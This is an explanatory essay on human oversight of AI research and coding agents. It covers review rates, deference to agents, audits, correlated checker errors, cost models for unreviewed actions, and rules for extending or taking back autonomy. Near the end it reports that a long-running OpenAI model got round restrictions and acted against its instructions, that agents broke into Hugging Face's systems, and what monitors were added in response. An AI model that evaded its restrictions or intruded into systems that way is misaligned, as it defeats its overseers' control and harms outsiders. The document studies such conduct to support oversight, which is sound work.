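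For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had 310 at the end. If these shares apply to the same months, the number with a human reviewer's comment rose from 39 to 65, so reviewers did more real reviewing than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

Measured quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures miss slower harm, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The result is less reassuring for research, because a faulty comparison can go unnoticed in a report for months, while faulty software often fails in front of a user.

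People who run many agents may have had less of their work reviewed even before they had them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. For people running fleets of agents, the share of pull requests that another person reviewed had dropped below 30%. In early 2024, before they had such agents, their share was already only about 50%, compared with about 80% for pull requests in general. Pull requests with signs of AI use had a median review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than the others, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific people seem to account for much of it.

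*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. It suggests that many of these dealt with easy tasks, so a missing review doesn't always mean neglect.

AI-written changes may also take more of a reviewer's time. In company data from He and colleagues, they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so longer waits may explain part of the delay in their data.

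Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. At those figures, there is more than twice as much coding activity per release as before. Slow review could partly explain the gap, but so could slow testing or code that nobody needed.

### Deferring without noticing

A supervisor who has enough time to review the work may still not judge it independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report an experiment in which 50 analysts worked with an agent for about an hour. All had experience in causal inference, which means using data to work out what causes what. They estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

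Each analyst had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. Each choice was between two defensible options, and without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Analysts followed the agent's preference in 86% of these choices, when 50% would have meant that it had no influence. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that analysts who had taken a side before hearing the agent's arguments switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

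The agent's preferred final recommendation had a smaller effect. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% otherwise, but this difference could be due to chance. The agent's preferences on the four earlier choices, however, were enough to predict 82% of final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Choosing the methods may therefore determine much of the conclusion.

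The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. A laboratory therefore can't find out by asking its supervisors whether they defer to an agent.

The experiment shows that a supervisor can keep the formal right to choose methods while the agent makes most of the choices. This is Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, applied to research agents. Both options were reasonable, so the analysts weren't wrong to accept the agent's suggestion, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad method.

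The researchers made the agent's preferences unusually strong to measure their effect, so its influence in ordinary work may be weaker. They tested one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all three researchers have ties to Anthropic, which develops the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

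Working with the agent may still have been worthwhile. The 50 analysts with an agent took a median of 65 minutes, and 3 of them made serious errors of method. The 11 who chose to work without AI took a median of 90 minutes, and 6 of them made serious errors. They also had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show how much the agent helped.

In the experiment, the agent at least argued openly for its choice. Nesta, a British innovation charity that tested agents on data analysis, reports that the agents often make such decisions invisibly and confidently, and are wrong too often. A supervisor who doesn't know about a decision can't overrule it.

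### Why attention lapses

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on people who monitor automated systems. They found that people check automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts do this as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't fix it. People also tend to follow faulty advice from an automated aid, or to overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and training and instructions don't prevent this.

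A supervisor with several agents works under these conditions, because each review takes attention away from the others. A more reliable agent could make the problem worse, because she finds fewer errors and so has less reason to expect them. Suppose the share of an agent's results that are wrong falls from 20% to 5%, but she relaxes and catches only 20% of the wrong ones instead of 80%. In both cases, 4% of all results are wrong and get past her.

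Expertise may not protect a supervisor from missing errors. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms, in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six people is a small sample, but the result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about experts.

She can't fix this simply by trying harder. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that effective oversight has four components. The user needs to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it does, have real control over it, and step in before a small divergence causes serious harm. Stepping in depends on the other three. In the filter project, a stop button wouldn't help the supervisor much if the agent's log left out which runs it had discarded.

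Passi and Singh therefore want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight with users. A study of one laboratory can't show how much each component matters elsewhere. But fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, depends on the agent's design as well as the supervisor's diligence, since a clear log shortens every review.

### Audits and planted errors

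A supervisor who can't review everything properly can audit a random sample instead. Suppose her agents produce 100 results a month, 10 of them wrong, and she has ten hours for review. She could spend 6 minutes on each result and catch perhaps 30% of the errors, or three. Or she could spend half an hour on each of 20 randomly chosen results and catch 90% of the errors in them, or about two.

The audit catches slightly fewer errors, but it gives her a much better estimate of how many there are. It may also reveal a misunderstanding that other copies of the agent share, which she can then look for in the remaining 80 results. But a small audit can't show that agents are very reliable. If she finds no errors in 20 results, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Sixty results without errors would lower that limit to about 5%. Both figures assume that she recognises every error she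 sees.

She can test that assumption by having a colleague plant known errors in the work. If she finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 9 real ones in the same review, there were probably about 15 real errors, of which she missed 6. This estimate is rough, since finding 6 of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. It is also too optimistic if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, as errors of judgement often are. Planted errors may also help against complacency, because they give her something to find. The colleague has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone uses the results.

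He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. At He's company, the typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. A target based only on how much work people review would count a silent approval the same as a review with comments.

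### Tests and reviews by other models

A supervisor can also do some of her work before the agent starts. In the filter project, she could write down that the filter succeeds only if it raises the score on a held-back test by at least 2 points, averaged over five pairs of runs. Then she doesn't have to decide whether a gain of 1.4 points is good enough after reading the agent's argument that it is. A test like this can also raise fan-out. If an agent runs for 30 minutes at a time and the test cuts the time she spends on each result from 15 minutes to 6, fan-out doubles from three to six.

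According to Mediafax, Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly propose that an agent should ask for the expert's opinion before giving its own, and should present the arguments for both options. Their results suggest that asking first won't be enough, because analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. If the supervisor writes down her choice, she can at least see how often she changes her mind. To keep the decision in her hands, she could require a reason from the data before changing her choice. A test written beforehand catches only the errors it covers, and an error in the test itself will get through.

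Review by another model is cheap enough to apply to everything. The experience of He's company counts modestly in its favour, since quality measures held steady while automated review took over much of the work. But a second model helps less than its error rate suggests if it misses the same things as the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this, based on older work on software reliability. The share of tasks on which an error gets past both models is

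(average chance of an error) × (average chance that the checker misses it) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two chances rise and fall together. In this invented example, half of the tasks are easy and half are hard.

| Tasks | Agent makes an error | Checker misses it | Error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard half | 35% | 45% | 15.75% |
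| All | 20% | 25% | 8% |

Multiplying the averages suggests that 5% of tasks end in an unnoticed error, but the true figure is 8%, because the checker and the agent tend to fail on the same tasks. People's errors can overlap too. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs written independently by different people often failed on the same inputs. Models trained on the same text should share even more errors, because a mistake that looks normal to one will probably look normal to the other. Ghanem also cites evidence from Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. He presents his broader claim, that models fail together when they write, defend and attack software, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

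A supervisor can measure the overlap by comparing how often the checker misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors that someone else planted. In the example, it misses 40% of the agent's errors (8 of every 20) but only 25% of errors planted evenly across all tasks. The ratio is 1.6, while a ratio of 1 would mean that the agent and the checker fail independently. The supervisor has to find the agent's own errors by some method other than the checker, so this measurement is a good use for some of her audits.

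Simple programs can provide the independence that a second model lacks. In the filter project, a script that searches the training text for exact copies of the test questions does not share the agent's assumptions. But it will miss reworded test questions, and no such check can reveal that she set the wrong question. On the judgements that remain hers, she should form her own view before reading the other model's review because, as Ghanem points out, someone who reads a machine's verdict first is no longer an independent check on it.

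## Which decisions to hand over and when to extend them

A supervisor who can't review everything properly has to choose which actions the agent can take without her review. A single level of autonomy doesn't suit a whole project, because its decisions carry very different risks. A badly named file harms hardly anyone, but if the agent releases a false result, other people may build on it for months.

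### The cost of leaving an action unreviewed

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model for this choice. It applies to a class of similar actions. Let a be the share of them that the agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed one, meaning the chance that it is wrong times the damage it would do. Errors also spread through later actions that nobody reviewed, so harm per action rises to h(1 + βa), where β measures how strongly they spread. The average cost per action is

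T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

This is lowest where its slope, −c + h + 2βha, is zero, which gives the best unreviewed share:

a* = (c − h)/(2βh).

If the formula gives more than 1, the supervisor should review none of these actions, and if it gives less than 0, she should review them all. The table assumes that a review costs $10 and β is 1.5. Reviewing everything costs $10 per action, whatever the harm.

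| Expected harm per action | Best unreviewed share | Cost at the best share | Cost with no reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 1 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| $3 | 0.78 | $7.28 | $7.50 |
| $5 | 0.33 | $9.17 | $12.50 |
| $8 | 0.08 | $9.92 | $20.00 |
| $10 | 0 | $10.00 | $25.00 |

The book contains two mistakes. It gives a share of 0.78 when harm is "a third" of the review cost, but the equation gives 0.67 at exactly a third and 0.78 at a ratio of 0.30. It also says that full autonomy is never worthwhile when errors spread, but under its equation full autonomy is best whenever h is no more than c/(1 + 2β), which is a quarter of the review cost here.

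Putting each action in the right class matters more than finding the exact share to review. When the harm is $3, reviewing nothing costs only 3% more than reviewing the best share, and when it is $8, reviewing everything costs less than 1% more. But a supervisor who mistakes $8 actions for $3 ones, and leaves 78% of them unreviewed, pays $15.70 per action instead of $9.92.

She can also limit how far errors spread by starting each experiment from a clean saved copy. Cutting β from 1.5 to 0.5 raises the best share of $5 actions to leave unreviewed from a third to all of them.

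Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured h or β for agents in real use. They suggest that readers log an agent's actions for a week, mark which ones someone reviewed and which did harm, and estimate h and β from the log.

The model also assumes that a review removes all the harm. If a review removes only half, and the rest doesn't spread, the best share of the $8 actions to leave unreviewed rises from 0.08 to 0.25, because each review prevents less harm. The model leaves out the time the agent spends waiting for a review and what the supervisor learns from it about the agent's reliability. It also uses averages, so a very rare disaster may hardly affect the answer even if the laboratory couldn't survive it.

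Two limits can override the formula. The law may require a person to decide, as European data protection law does for some decisions with legal effects on individuals. The supervisor may also be unable to review enough actions. If her agents take 200 actions a day and she can review 40, at least 80% will go unreviewed.

### Five roles and six stages

A supervisor has more options than reviewing an action or letting it through. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five roles that a user can have, in order of increasing autonomy for the agent:

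- An operator plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps when she asks.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
- A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which asks for her advice and preferences along the way.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
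- An observer can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but can't otherwise change what it does.

A human supervisor frames the choice when she acts as a consultant, but the agent frames it when she acts as an approver. Before writing a report, for example, the agent would ask a consultant what the report should achieve, whereas it would pick a format itself and ask an approver to confirm it.

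Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. They recommend making the user an operator for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and an approver where there are many small decisions. They see little reason to make the user only an observer, except where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world or human involvement would make the result worse.

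A supervisor can take different roles at different stages of one project. The figures below are invented for the filter project and all use β = 1.5.

| Stage | Decision | Review cost | Expected harm | Best unreviewed share | Her role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Whether to study the filter at all | $100 | $600 | 0 | Operator |
| Designing | Which test to use | $50 | $200 | 0 | Collaborator |
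| Coding | One change to the filter's code | $25 | $7.50 | 0.78 | Approver |
| Running | Launching one small training run | $10 | $2 | 1 | Observer |
| Interpreting | One claim in the summary | $50 | $40 | 0.08 | Consultant |
| Publishing | Releasing the result | $100 | $1,000 | 0 | Operator |

For one-off decisions, such as the choice of question, a share means little, and a zero just means that she decides herself. The agent's skill affects the chance of an error, but the damage an error would do matters just as much. Agents often fail when they launch training runs, but a small failed run wastes only a few dollars, so she can let the agent launch small runs on its own. A run that uses $5,000 of computing is a different class of decision, even though the command is almost the same.

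People who use coding agents already divide decisions roughly along these lines. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In Bailyn's terms, they mostly kept strategic autonomy and delegated operational autonomy.

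How much a supervisor can usefully delegate also seems to depend on how well she knows the subject. Anthropic found that each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, it found that 15% of novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. But one of Anthropic's own models rated both the users' expertise and the sessions' success, and it may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went well.

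Agents increasingly pass parts of a job to other agents, which can undo a supervisor's choices about which decisions to hand over. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover loses 3% of what the supervisor intended, a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. They recommend that no agent receive more authority than the one that gave it the task. Under this rule, an agent that isn't allowed to publish a result can't get another agent to publish it.

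### When to extend autonomy

The cost model suggests a test for extending autonomy. In the filter project, reviewing a code change costs $25, so full autonomy is worthwhile once the expected harm per change falls to a quarter of that, or $6.25. If a wrong change does $150 of damage on average, the agent can get up to about 4% of its changes wrong. About 70 checked changes in a row without an error would be good evidence, at the usual 95% level, that the agent meets this standard.

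If a wrong change did $1,500 of damage, the supervisor would need about 720 changes without an error. A good record can therefore justify handing over decisions within weeks where a mistake would do little damage, but the evidence may take years to collect where mistakes are expensive. In those cases, she would do better to reduce the potential damage first, for example by letting the agent work only on a copy of the data.

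Feng and colleagues propose a different test, called an assisted evaluation. The agent first tries a set of tasks without help. If it doesn't reach the required success rate, a person gives it the help an approver would, then the help a consultant would, and so on until it does. The least help it needs to succeed indicates how much autonomy it can handle. This tests whether the agent finishes the work, but not how much damage it does when it fails, so a supervisor needs both tests.

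They also suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. The certificate would cover a particular model with particular tools in a particular setting, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. A supervisor can apply the same rule without a certificate. When a new model replaces the old one, the old model's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform, so she should return to closer review until the new model has a record of its own.

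She should also keep checking a random sample after extending autonomy. Suppose she checks ten changes a week and returns to full review if she finds two or more errors. With a true error rate of 4%, she will do this needlessly in about 6% of weeks. If an update raises the rate to 20%, she has a 62% chance of noticing in the first week.

### What users do as they gain experience

Most people extend autonomy without any such test. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

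Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users supervise more closely. A new user who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it, while a user with automatic approval has to interrupt. To compare their vigilance, we would also need to know how often new users refused. Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight. About a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and people who had bad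 experiences with automatic approval may have stopped using the program before their 750th session.

The study doesn't link either habit to the quality of the finished work, so it shows only how much autonomy users are comfortable giving, which may be more or less than is best for their results. Software is also unusually easy to test, as Anthropic acknowledges, so researchers who can't quickly check a conclusion have less reason to follow these users' example.

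### When to take control back

A single error may be bad luck or the first of several. An agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the output from that edit may then mislead it again. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, use a model in which each incident raises the chance of another for a while. In its simplest form, the rate of incidents at a given time is

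normal rate + the remaining effect of every past incident.

Suppose the agent in the filter project normally has 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident raises that rate by 0.3, an increase that halves every hour. The rate is 0.4 just after an incident, 0.175 after two hours, and almost back to normal after four. By the square-root rule, a fourfold rate halves the best review interval, so the supervisor should check after about 1.6 hours instead of 3.2, then gradually lengthen the interval again.

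Yan and colleagues used records of coding agents in five software projects to test whether real incidents cluster like this. They fitted one model that took earlier incidents into account and one that didn't, then tested both on 78 further sessions containing 52 incidents. The first model predicted the timing modestly better, with roughly a fifth more likelihood per incident. It also did better on a second data set of 9,017 decisions, 270 of which were failures. They call these analyses exploratory, and their labels for the coding incidents are provisional.

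Incidents may cluster because one causes the next, or because some tasks are harder than others. The statistical controls don't rule out the second explanation, because they cover the project and some other circumstances but not everything that makes a task hard. A recent incident is a warning under either explanation, so the difference hardly affects when to take control back, but it matters a great deal for when to return it. If errors cause further errors, the supervisor can correct the agent's notes, wait for a period without incidents and hand the work back. If the task is too hard for the agent, a period without incidents while the supervisor is in charge doesn't show how the agent will do once she leaves.

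Yan and colleagues then trained a program in a simulated project to decide when a person should take over, how much to check and when to hand back. The program did better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout. The best amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly one incident led to others. When the agent started in charge, a person controlled the project 0.9% of the time when this effect was at half its standard strength, 46.4% at standard strength and 73.6% at one and a half times standard strength. Raising the cost of human time from 75% to 125% of its standard value also cut human control from 76% to 14%.

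These percentages describe the simulation, and nobody knows which setting resembles a real laboratory. The model assumes that the supervisor sees each incident promptly, but many of an agent's errors stay hidden until someone looks for them. It controls only how soon a handover is likely to happen, so a supervisor needs a separate stop button for emergencies.

Handovers take time, so handing a decision back to the agent should require more evidence than taking it over. If the supervisor takes over after two errors in ten checks and hands back after one clean check, control may switch repeatedly. Requiring twenty clean checks before she hands back would prevent most of these switches.

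### How OpenAI paused a model and restored it

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of staff access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods, then paused that access. When earlier models ran into a technical restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and it sometimes got round restrictions and acted against its instructions. OpenAI's tests before this internal release hadn't revealed the behavior that led to the pause.

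Some of the unwanted behaviour consisted of steps that each looked acceptable, though nobody would have approved the whole sequence. This is a serious weakness of per-action approval, because a supervisor can read every request carefully and still miss their combined effect.

OpenAI made four changes before restoring access. It built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

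OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

This account comes from OpenAI itself and gives no detection rates. The replays came from the kinds of incident that had shaped the new safeguards, so they are better evidence about known failures than about new ones. Still, any supervisor could sensibly copy the sequence of pausing, finding out what the old checks missed, testing the new ones on past failures, and then returning only a small part of the autonomy at first.

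### Three views of how much autonomy agents should have

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' trust and habits had been limiting the agent's autonomy. Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make similar arguments, according to The Decoder.

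If this view is right, a supervisor who approves every action spends her attention on steps that rarely need it. Only 0.8% of the actions in a large sample from Anthropic's customers appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic therefore opposes rules that would require human approval of every action, and says people should instead be able to monitor the work and intervene.

The weakest part of the case is a comparison with METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. A 50% chance of success is too low for most unsupervised work, and Anthropic concedes that the horizon isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn. Anthropic also sells the agent and used its own model to judge whether the staff's tasks had succeeded.

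In an October 2026 essay, Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, argue that increasing agents' autonomy is the wrong goal. With most agents, a person gives an instruction, walks away and checks the result at the end. Unger and Narayanan would prefer that developers build agents that show their sources, assumptions and uncertainties as they work, respond quickly enough for a real conversation, and let people steer them continually. They ask readers to imagine coding agents that produced only finished programs, without readable code. Programmers could use these programs but could hardly improve them, and they think agents in many other fields already put people in this position.

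The cost model supports their argument in part, since it shows that better tools for collaboration can make less autonomy the more productive choice. If a more legible agent cuts the cost of a review from $10 to $5, and expected harm stays at $3, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed falls from 0.78 to 0.22. The supervisor reviews far more of the work, yet the average cost per action drops from $7.28 to $4.78.

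A person who steers one agent continually can't also supervise five others. Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment showed that working closely together doesn't guarantee independent judgement. The idea that faster agents would help people concentrate is a hypothesis, as Unger and Narayanan say.

The third view is that agents should get more autonomy only after safeguards have improved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, holds that monitoring, training and containment must get stronger as models advance. OpenAI published it after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also acknowledges that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what users want and act with unintended consequences. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that nobody should develop fully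 autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy.

The best argument for waiting is that extending autonomy too early may cause irreversible harm to outsiders, while extending it six months too late loses a laboratory some output, most of which it can make up. OpenAI's long-running model also shows that greater persistence can produce failures that tests on shorter work miss, so a good record on short tasks is weak evidence about long ones.

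But waiting alone doesn't produce safeguards. OpenAI found the gaps in its tests because staff were using the model under close watch, and a complete ban on use would have left those gaps hidden. Anyone who wants to wait should also specify which result would be good enough to end the wait, because otherwise the condition can always be changed.

### What evidence would decide between them

An experiment could compare the first two views. A laboratory would randomly assign similar research tasks to three arrangements: long unsupervised runs, the reviews it uses now, and continual steering by a person. Judges who didn't know the arrangement would count the usable results and search for hidden errors, and the laboratory would record every hour its supervisors spent. If long runs gave more usable results per dollar without adding serious errors, Anthropic's overhang would be real for that kind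 of work. If continual steering did better even after counting the extra hours, Unger and Narayanan would have the better case.

Such a trial couldn't settle whether the third view is right, because that view is mainly about rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, a laboratory would need about 30,000 runs without one. Even that might not be enough, because if a disaster cost $10 million, a one in 10,000 chance would mean $1,000 of expected harm per run, which is more than most reviews cost.

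Tests in a sealed environment could provide evidence sooner. Testers who had no part in building the safeguards could give the agent many chances to break its instructions, and record how often it did so and how often the monitor stopped it in time. The most informative figure would be the detection rate for kinds of failure the developers had never seen. The case for waiting would weaken if that rate stayed high as tasks grew from hours to days, but if it fell, supervisors would have good reason to keep runs short, however well the agent did on ordinary work.
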